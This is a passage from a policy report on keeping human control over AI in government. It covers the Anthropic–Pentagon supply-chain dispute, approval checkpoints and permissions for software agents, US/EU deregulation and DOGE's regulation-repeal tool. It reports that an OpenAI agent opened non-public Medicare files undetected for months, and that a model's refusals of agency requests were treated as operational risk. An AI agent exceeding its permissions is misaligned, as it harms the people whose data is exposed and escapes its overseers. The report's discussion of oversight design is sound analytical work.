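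No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Under the consensus rule, a single state could block a binding text in 2028 as well. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. A treaty made that way could set a clear standard for the countries that join, but the main producers of autonomous weapons might stay out.

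### When a supplier sets the limits

An AI supplier can also try to set limits in advance through its contract. In July 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the defence department. In a later dispute over its terms, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop the limits in February 2026.

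On 3 March the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two separate laws. Courts have since reached different conclusions about them:

- In August a federal court in California struck down the first designation and issued a permanent injunction. The law in question concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.
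- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. This law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the designation, not its public advocacy.

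The Washington court asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

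On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the department can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, although Mondaq notes that contractors have to remove them only on specific written direction.

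The department's worry about reliability is reasonable. If a model might refuse an order halfway through an operation, someone outside the chain of command, who answers to shareholders rather than voters, has a partial veto over the operation. A buyer may also decline a product whose terms it dislikes. But the department went further, because it can stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

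"All lawful purposes" is also a weaker assurance than it may sound, because Directive 3000.09 lets the department build autonomous weapons if senior officials approve, and no treaty forbids them. Anthropic's limit was stricter and would have added a contractual restriction on these weapons that neither Congress nor the department had adopted.

Whether Anthropic could have enforced it is much less clear. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that during the case the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, though the court noted that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A supplier that can't see how a military uses its model will struggle to know when somebody has broken the terms. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the court accepted those refusals as evidence of a risk.

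The department did not stop using Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The report doesn't show that this use broke either limit. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities". He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a much wider restriction than the two limits under negotiation.

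A vendor's terms can thus make a dispute public and force a government to say what it wants to do, but they are a fragile control on a government that can punish the vendor. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs. If the ruling stands, suppliers have a reason to ask for fewer limits on how agencies use their products. Even without a designation, an agency could avoid a vendor's limits by buying from a competitor that accepts any lawful use. Ordinary procurement rules let an agency set conditions for its supplier, so they don't help when the agency itself needs restraining.

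### Approving what an agent does

Civilian agencies are more likely to face the problem of control in advance with software agents. Suppose the benefits agency's agent takes 30 steps per claim, such as opening a record or drafting a letter. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, it takes three million steps. An official who had to approve every step would have about two seconds for each.

She would soon stop reading the requests. People who receive a stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless, begin to approve them automatically. This approval fatigue is a form of the learned carelessness that psychologists found in other automated work, and adding more requests makes it worse.

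Checkpoint approval reserves human attention for the steps that matter most. The organisation decides in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends this approach alongside limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. If the benefits agency required approval only before its agent stopped a payment or demanded money back, and this happened 10,000 times a year, the official would have nearly ten minutes for each request.

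The American defence department uses a checkpoint of this kind for its own software. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The developers remain fully accountable for the code. The department therefore has a firmer rule on who approves a change to safety-critical software than on how much judgment a commander must exercise over an autonomous weapon.

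A checkpoint's usefulness depends on what the official sees there. If the agent misread a payslip at step 4, its request for approval at step 29 may repeat the error without revealing it, so the request should include the payslip. Checkpoints also don't control the steps between them. An agent could do a lot of damage by sending a thousand letters to the wrong employers, even if no single letter seemed important enough to need approval. A daily limit on letters would contain that damage without requiring more approvals.

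Permissions work best when something other than the agent enforces them. If a database blocks the agent's access to medical files, the restriction doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. The agent should have its own account so that a manager can revoke its access without locking out the staff and can tell from the logs whether a person or the agent opened a file. Permissions that expire at the end of a task are safer than permanent ones, because nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

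An agent with few permissions will often get stuck and ask for help, and each request uses some of the time that the checkpoints were meant to save. An agency can start with narrow permissions and widen them as it learns from the logs what the agent needs, but widening them after every complaint about delay would defeat their purpose.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this only in August, so until then it had no reason to use whatever means it had of stopping the agent.

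DiNapoli compares the supervisor of a drone swarm to someone making popcorn in a microwave, who can't control each kernel but can switch off the oven if the popcorn starts to burn. That person is warned by the smell of smoke, but there is no comparable sign when a software agent reads a file it shouldn't, since the file stays where it was and looks the same afterwards.

The damage an agent does before anyone stops it depends on how fast it causes harm and on two delays:

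harm = rate × (time to notice + time to stop).

Suppose an agent wrongly opens 40 files a day and its operator can shut it down within a minute. If the operator takes 60 days to notice, the agent will have opened about 2,400 files. Noticing after one day would prevent 2,360 of those from being opened, while cutting the shutdown time from a minute to a second would prevent practically none.

Logs shorten the first delay only if somebody reads them or software raises an alarm. An agency could alert a named person whenever an agent tries to open a file outside its task, and keep the log where the agent can't change it. The organisation that holds the files also needs alerts, because it may have no control over the agent, and its own rules for using AI don't apply to agents that other people run.

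Agencies need to set checkpoints with the same care. Reading a record can be a serious action, because nobody can make a person's medical history private again once the wrong party has copied it. An agency that lists only payments and deletions as serious actions will leave out reading, perhaps because it seems reversible.

An agency can measure how quickly it notices an agent trying to exceed its permissions, much as it can test its reviewers with claims whose answers it already knows. Without warning the staff on duty, an authorised tester has an agent request a dummy file it isn't permitted to access, then records how long it takes for someone with the power to stop the agent to find out. A drill that begins when someone presses the stop button doesn't measure this delay.

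## What deregulation has changed so far

Testing reviewers and running drills cost money, and an agency is more likely to pay for them if a rule requires it. Since the start of 2025, the United States, the EU and Britain have loosened or postponed rules on AI, or proposed to. The table sorts the main measures by whose duties they reduce, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Whose duties | Effect on human control | Status |
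|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office's 2025 memo on agencies' own AI | Federal agencies | Removes notice to people affected and the choice of a human; keeps testing, oversight and appeal; moved the deadline to April 2026 | In force |
| US executive order against state AI laws | Mostly private firms, under state law | Removes no duty by itself | In force, but has displaced no state law |
| White House legislative framework | Mostly private firms, under state law | Would replace state rules with a lighter national standard | Proposal to Congress |
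| FRONTIER Act | Developers of the largest models | Would limit what states can require on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Bill, being rewritten |
| White House accord | Nobody's | Adds voluntary promises by six companies | Signed, unenforceable |
| EU Omnibus on AI | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems, including public bodies | Delays human oversight duties to December 2027 or August 2028 | In force |
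| EU proposal on GDPR Article 22 | Mainly private firms | Would make automated decisions about contracts easier; keeps human intervention on request | Proposal |
| UK reform of automated decisions | Mainly private firms | Replaces a ban with permission for most data; keeps human review on request | In force |

Governments can also weaken human control without changing any rule on AI, by cutting review staff or using AI to choose other regulations to repeal.

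### The rules for American agencies

American federal agencies get their rules on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under President Biden, OMB set these rules in the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. That April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10.

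The 2025 memo applies its safeguards only to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a decision or action with legal force or other significant consequences for people's rights, their access to services such as housing or credit, their health and safety, or certain public assets. The memo also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding who gets a federal benefit and detecting benefit fraud. If the benefits agency were federal, its model would be presumed high-impact. The official's signature would not change that, because OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

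Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They have to test it before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer a review or appeal, and let users and the public give feedback. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. Most of these requirements come from the 2024 memo, but the wording differs in ways that matter for human control. In 2024, the last four duties in the table applied only to AI that affected people's rights.

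| Duty | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Must show that the system brings its expected benefits and that its risks are under control | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes and come with a plan to reduce risks |
| Independent review | Before launch, then at least once a year | As part of the impact assessment |
| Human oversight | Agency identifies decisions that AI may not take without additional oversight | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
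| Training | Covers problems such as automation bias | Covers how to interpret output and "manage associated risks" |
| Appeal | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Notice | Agency tells people when AI led to a decision against them | None |
| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
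| Consultation | Agency consults affected communities and uses what they say | People can submit feedback, where appropriate |

The loss of notice probably matters most to a claimant. She still has a human review, but nobody has to tell her that AI was involved. Benefits law may entitle her to a letter with reasons, but she would have little cause to ask whether a model misreads irregular earnings unless she found the system in the agency's public inventory and guessed that it had flagged her claim.

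OMB also dropped the passages that treated the reviewer as a possible source of failure. The 2024 memo required training to combat automation bias, and it required impact assessments to consider how human users could make a system fail. This was one of the better parts of the old rules, because reviewers often miss errors. But neither memo made agencies measure how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch, so the evidence Green wants from agencies was also missing before deregulation.

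The new memo is stricter in one respect. Whoever accepts the risk of a high-impact system must sign the impact assessment, and must receive any comments from the independent reviewer before deciding. This partly satisfies the tracing condition, because the system then has a named person who had the chance to understand it.

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in several ways. Under both memos, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Under a new exemption, pilots have to follow the minimum practices only "where practicable". The chief AI officer must approve the pilot, and it must be limited in scale and duration, but OMB sets no maximum for either. If the benefits agency called its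 first 10,000 claims a pilot, the model would mark about 500 of them wrongly while the exemption applied.

An agency can also decide that a system on the presumed list isn't high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could decide this, after a documented risk assessment. Now another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing.

Agencies usually justify such a decision by arguing that the AI's output is not a principal basis for what they do. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls this test "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, says in the same article that the test may be a loophole, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive asks roughly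 that question. The principal-basis test predates the deregulation, since the 2024 memo also used it. Under either memo, an agency could claim that an official's judgment was the real basis for a refusal, even if the official had only a minute to form it.

The 2025 memo also gave agencies more time. They had to adopt the 2024 practices by 1 December 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year, so most of the safeguards should have been in place when OMB replaced the memo four months later. The new deadline was 3 April 2026. OMB says the 2025 memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it to enforce either date in court.

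### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. They classed 12% as high-impact, down from about 16% in the corresponding categories in 2024. This drop is poor evidence of looser rules. NASA alone increased its reported uses from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and FedScoop's figures imply that the number of risky uses across all agencies rose from roughly 340 to more than 400. GovExec (2026) puts the number of high-impact uses in 2025 at 445, of which 215 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

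Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Together with the 445 high-impact uses, that makes 555 that agencies at least suspected of being high-impact, and about one in five of those were not subject to the minimum practices.

When the deadline arrived, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn or rolled back four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short of the requirements. NASA said the right guardrails were in place for its one high-impact system, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact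 systems.

Some agencies complied by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy decided that two general office assistants from Microsoft were not high-impact, which may well be right, since few officials would base a decision mainly on one. FedScoop found few waivers in use. One was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact. Agencies probably preferred to reclassify because waivers leave a public record and need a senior official's decision.

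The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the immigration and border agencies, did not update its January AI inventory until July. The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted what it had published about the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate tracking tool back to "pilot", a status exempt from the minimum practices, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The entries on that tool's safeguards, which had all read "in-progress", disappeared.

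Some entries were better. The department reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process was "not applicable". It also retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. The inventory doesn't show whether the minimum practices led to that decision.

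Audits are better evidence than inventories, which agencies compile about themselves. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose its work, such as which returns to examine. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the other three had assessments made under older guidance. Four had no records of data-quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data, and they may have, but the missing records matter because the systems drew on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

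IRS managers told the auditors that, as of July 2026, the Treasury had not given them guidance on implementing the memo. The managers had also chosen not to prioritize standard procedures for data checks, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The IRS promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply or stop.

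An agency that reports no high-impact AI systems may not have checked carefully. The Small Business Administration reported none in the spring, but in September its inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Not all of this can be blamed on the 2025 memo. Inventories had errors and gaps under Biden too, and no comparable audit shows how agencies would have done if the first deadline had stood. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that the new memo kept many of the old practices, which he took as a sign of broad support for them. In 2026 agencies could miss the deadline and keep their systems running, which suggests that enforcement is the weaker point.

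### Fewer people to do the reviewing

The IRS also had fewer people to do the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who spent all or part of their time on AI between January and May 2025. Most of them designed, developed or oversaw AI projects. Over the same period, the team that governs the agency's AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involve some contracting, and the procurement office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June. Officials struggled to answer questions about contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left.

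Meanwhile, the IRS kept adding AI systems. Its inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and the tax inspector general counted 225 that December. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. But if the governance team was still at its reduced size, each member had about seven times as many uses to oversee as before the cuts. A hiring freeze and a limit of one new employee for every four who leave make it hard to rebuild the team. When GAO asked, the IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed.

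The loss of ordinary tax staff may do more lasting damage. When auditors examine returns, they also find out whether the software picked the right ones. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data for training and updating their models. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it dismissed the official who audits its random sample. It would keep using the model to mark claims without knowing whether the model's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 90%.

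By May 2025, the IRS unit that detects fraudulent refunds had lost 18% of its staff. The tax inspector general estimated that this could let through nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds in the next filing season, according to Accounting Today's *IRS faces major management challenges in FY 2026*. This is a forecast, and the report doesn't separate the work of staff from that of their software.

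These cuts were part of a general reduction of the federal workforce. They changed no rule on AI, so they would not appear in a list of repealed regulations. Their effects can be repaired. In February 2026, the IRS brought back a review of high-impact systems by its own tax specialists, data scientists and lawyers. The quality of that review will depend on how much time they have for it.

The armed forces have a similar shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Defense Department, found that the office in charge of responsible AI lacked the workforce it needed, while the department reported 378 uses of AI and had a new strategy that prioritizes speed.

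### The attempt to override state laws

Most of the American debate about deregulating AI concerns private companies. Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and many states have written AI laws of their own. The Trump administration and much of the industry want federal law to pre-empt the state laws.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which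 federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law.

The pressure may still have affected state legislation. Utah's House was considering a bill that would have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department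 and by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A state that expects to be sued or to lose money may give up a rule that courts would have upheld.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. A House draft of June 2026 would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would set only minimum requirements, so more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech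 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic control makes a broad override less likely, although Trump can veto a bill he considers too strict.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules burden national companies, especially smaller ones. Some state laws, for example, require a website to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do that. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports the views of Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill. Fiefia thinks states can test different approaches for Congress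 to learn from, and says of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's example is a real problem, but Congress could solve it by making the rules consistent at either a high or a low level of protection. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker support for his case, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

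Pre-emption would affect people inside a government agency mainly by limiting what they can find out about the AI they use. If states could not require developers to disclose risks or report incidents, a state benefits agency might not learn that its language model tends to leave medical evidence out of summaries. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate those who use AI and set terms for their own purchases, so the agency could ask for this information in its contract. Its officials would keep whatever duties state law gives them.

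### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

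The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't change any agency's or company's legal duties. If the companies keep their promises, their auditors may find faults that also affect government users, but agencies can't insist on seeing the findings. The accord also doesn't cover how agencies review decisions. Its main importance for deregulation may be political, because a government that can point to voluntary promises can more easily argue that binding rules are unnecessary.

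### Europe postpones its oversight duties

The EU has kept its human oversight duties but delayed them. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it is not purely deregulatory.

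The delay applies to both suppliers and users. A supplier has 16 more months before it must build a benefits model that people can interpret, override and stop. A benefits agency has the same 16 months before it must assign and support competent overseers and assess the model's effects on fundamental rights.

The European Commission's main argument for waiting was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn phrases such as "appropriate" oversight into requirements an engineer can check, and a company that has to comply without them may spend money on the wrong design. This is a fair reason to postpone suppliers' duties, but a much weaker reason to postpone a public body's duty to give its overseers training and authority, because the body can start on that without the standards.

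The delay could last longer than 16 months for some systems. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply if those systems were already in use when the rules began to apply. A later start date probably adds more systems to that group. An agency that buys a model in 2027 may therefore not have to meet the oversight rules for almost three years, as long as it doesn't significantly change the model's design.

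European claimants still have some protection in the meantime. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions, and the SCHUFA ruling covers scores that others draw on strongly. But both depend on the weak threshold of human involvement, whereas the AI Act's oversight duties would have applied whether or not an official signed the decision.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing Article 22, in a bill separate from the Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the bill before it changes anything, and they appear not to have done so yet. A company may currently automate a decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. Regulators read the word strictly, so a company fails the test if it could reasonably have used a less intrusive method. Under the proposal, a company could pass the test even if a human could have made the decision.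 A bank could then automate more of its lending, but applicants would keep their right to ask for human intervention. A benefits agency would gain little, because it relies on legislation rather than a contract with the claimant.

### Using AI to choose what to repeal

In 2025 the American government also used AI to help deregulate. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump created that January, built a tool to find federal regulations that no statute requires. According to *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* (Washington Post, 2025), which drew on an internal presentation and interviews with officials, the tool was to review about 200,000 regulations, and DOGE aimed to eliminate about half of them. A White House spokesman said at the time that nobody had approved a single plan.

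The presentation claimed that the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in less than two weeks. It also claimed that the tool had written all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers and borrowers. A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, sometimes reporting that a regulation went beyond the law when the wording was correct.

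Agency staff were supposed to check the output. Wired had described a similar exercise at the housing department a few months earlier, in *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI to Rewrite Regulations* (2025). Staff there received a spreadsheet of passages the AI had flagged as overreach by the department, with suggested replacements, and had to justify any objection. The department's lawyers then looked at the results.

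This is an unpromising way to run a review, because a busy employee has to make a case for disagreeing with the AI but can agree without writing anything. Sterz and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure can keep reviewers quiet. Reviewers probably had little time, too. One person checking 1,083 sections in two working weeks would have had about four minutes for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about forty. A lawyer may have to read a statute, its amendments and the court decisions on it to decide whether it requires a regulation. The employee who found the errors shows that knowledgeable staff can catch them, but we can't tell from one person's account how many got through.

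American law normally provides another check by requiring agencies to give public notice and take comments before they repeal a regulation, as they must before issuing one. In April 2025, however, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to skip this procedure when repealing regulations they considered clearly unlawful, wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed. The tool looks for regulations that go beyond the law, so if it flags one by mistake, an agency could repeal it without the comments that might have exposed the error.

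A mistaken repeal could also remove human control over other government decisions. For example, the tool might wrongly report that no statute requires a hearing before a tenant loses housing assistance, and a reviewer with four minutes to check might agree. If an official then signed the repeal, later tenants could lose their assistance without a chance to be heard.

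## Whether less regulation means less human control

A tenant who loses her right to a hearing has less control over what the state does to her. Most deregulation is harder to judge. Critics can argue from three premises that it reduces human control in general:

1. Meaningful control requires information, time, authority and evidence, all of which cost money.
2. Organisations provide too little of these unless they have an enforceable duty to provide them.
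3. Deregulation removes or delays such duties.

Less regulation means less human control only if the duties a government removes gave somebody information, time, authority or evidence, and some rules on AI never did.

### Duties that add no control

Real control requires a lot of staff time. In the benefits agency, testing the official takes two colleagues a full year, and suspending the model's refusals requires about ten people to decide those claims instead. A minister needs only a one-page letter to give a manager the power to suspend the model, but the manager can make little use of that power without the ten people.

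But a rule can cost an agency money without adding any human control. When the official reviews every mark, she adds more errors than she removes. If the legislature repealed the rule that she must sign each one, fewer claimants would get a wrong decision, and she would have a year to audit a random sample instead.

This works only if the agency spends her salary on the audit instead of saving it. A legislature that wants to guarantee the audit has to replace the duty to sign with a duty to audit, which changes the rules without necessarily reducing them. Bringing people back can also be hard. Bogiatzis-Gibbons mentions in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that after an American state withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system, its social work remained automated and deskilled.

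### What organisations do unprompted

Companies sometimes restrain themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Mythos model generally available because of its hacking abilities, although no American law required this. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* how Anthropic worked with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase to fix the weaknesses the model had found.

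City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If he is right, a government that promises never to intervene weakens the self-regulation it hopes to rely on.

A House of Commons committee heard AI developers promise not to release unsafe models. But the companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees told the committee about commercial pressures and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns. After recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company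 reports "have proven insufficient".

Public agencies have different incentives from private companies. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that users can leave an AI product that doesn't meet their needs. People claiming benefits don't have that option. The ICO says that when an automated decision goes wrong, the person affected often bears the consequences rather than the organisation.

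A review that increases errors may still save an agency money. Suppose each claim is worth £2,000. If the official reviewed only the "pay" marks at her usual rates, she would stop 800 wrong payments and create 2,340 wrong refusals. Total errors would rise from 5,000 to 6,540, but the agency would pay out about £6.3 million less. If she reviewed only the "refuse" marks, total errors would fall to 4,310, and the agency would pay out about £3.4 million more. Successful appeals would narrow the gap, but an agency concerned only with its budget would still tend to choose the arrangement that was worse for claimants.

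Few officials are that cynical, and ministers fear scandals like the one that led the Dutch government to resign. But reputational pressure works slowly. Robodebt continued for almost three years after it had drawn heavy public criticism. The savings from automation can also be large. The ICO reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

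Some evidence shows what public bodies do when nobody makes them check the technology they use. A House of Lords committee found that suppliers of police technology often made untested claims about their products and that users could be deferential, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police use of AI must not undermine human rights*. Without a register, outsiders found it almost impossible to learn where the police used particular algorithms. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, says it discovered in 2019 that the Department for Work and Pensions was using an algorithm to choose people for fraud investigations.

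In a 2024 survey cited by the ICO, 67% of organisations using AI said they checked its output significantly. But when the ICO audited recruitment tools, it found that some let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and it found gaps in testing for accuracy and bias. Data protection law already applied to these tools, just as OMB's memo applied to the American agencies that missed its deadline. A duty may therefore achieve little if nobody enforces it.

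The second premise is fairly convincing for public agencies, because claimants can't go elsewhere and wrongly refusing claims can save the agency money. It is less convincing for companies, which can lose customers, though customers have to know about a fault before they can leave because of it.

### The law that remains

A government that repeals its rules on AI still has a constitution, administrative law and equality law. Courts have used all three against the kinds of decisions that agencies automate.

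The US Constitution requires due process before the government takes away a benefit. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. A claimant could use this test to demand a proper review of an automated refusal. But to show that review would reduce errors, she needs error rates that only the agency can measure. If the agency no longer has to test its model, she may have no such evidence to give the court.

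English courts have also examined how automated systems work. Universal Credit's software could count two monthly wages in one month when a payday fell on a weekend. Four single mothers challenged the government's refusal to correct this fault, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the refusal was irrational. Because the ruling dealt with a rule that affected many people, it achieved more than four successful individual appeals would have.

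In another case that year, the court held that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty because they had never properly checked whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court said this did not excuse the police. Privacy International therefore goes too far when it says that no existing legal framework has been applied to facial recognition in Britain.

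These cases needed determined claimants and good lawyers. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that large parts of the public sector, including benefits and tax administration, have no regulator for their use of AI. He said that redress was expensive and unlikely to succeed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. The solicitor Ravi Naik told the same inquiry that suing a private company over one's rights could cost a seven-figure sum, but that most people whose human rights the government had violated would get legal aid. His view of legal aid is probably too optimistic for benefits claimants, since legal aid in England stopped covering most ordinary benefit disputes in 2013.

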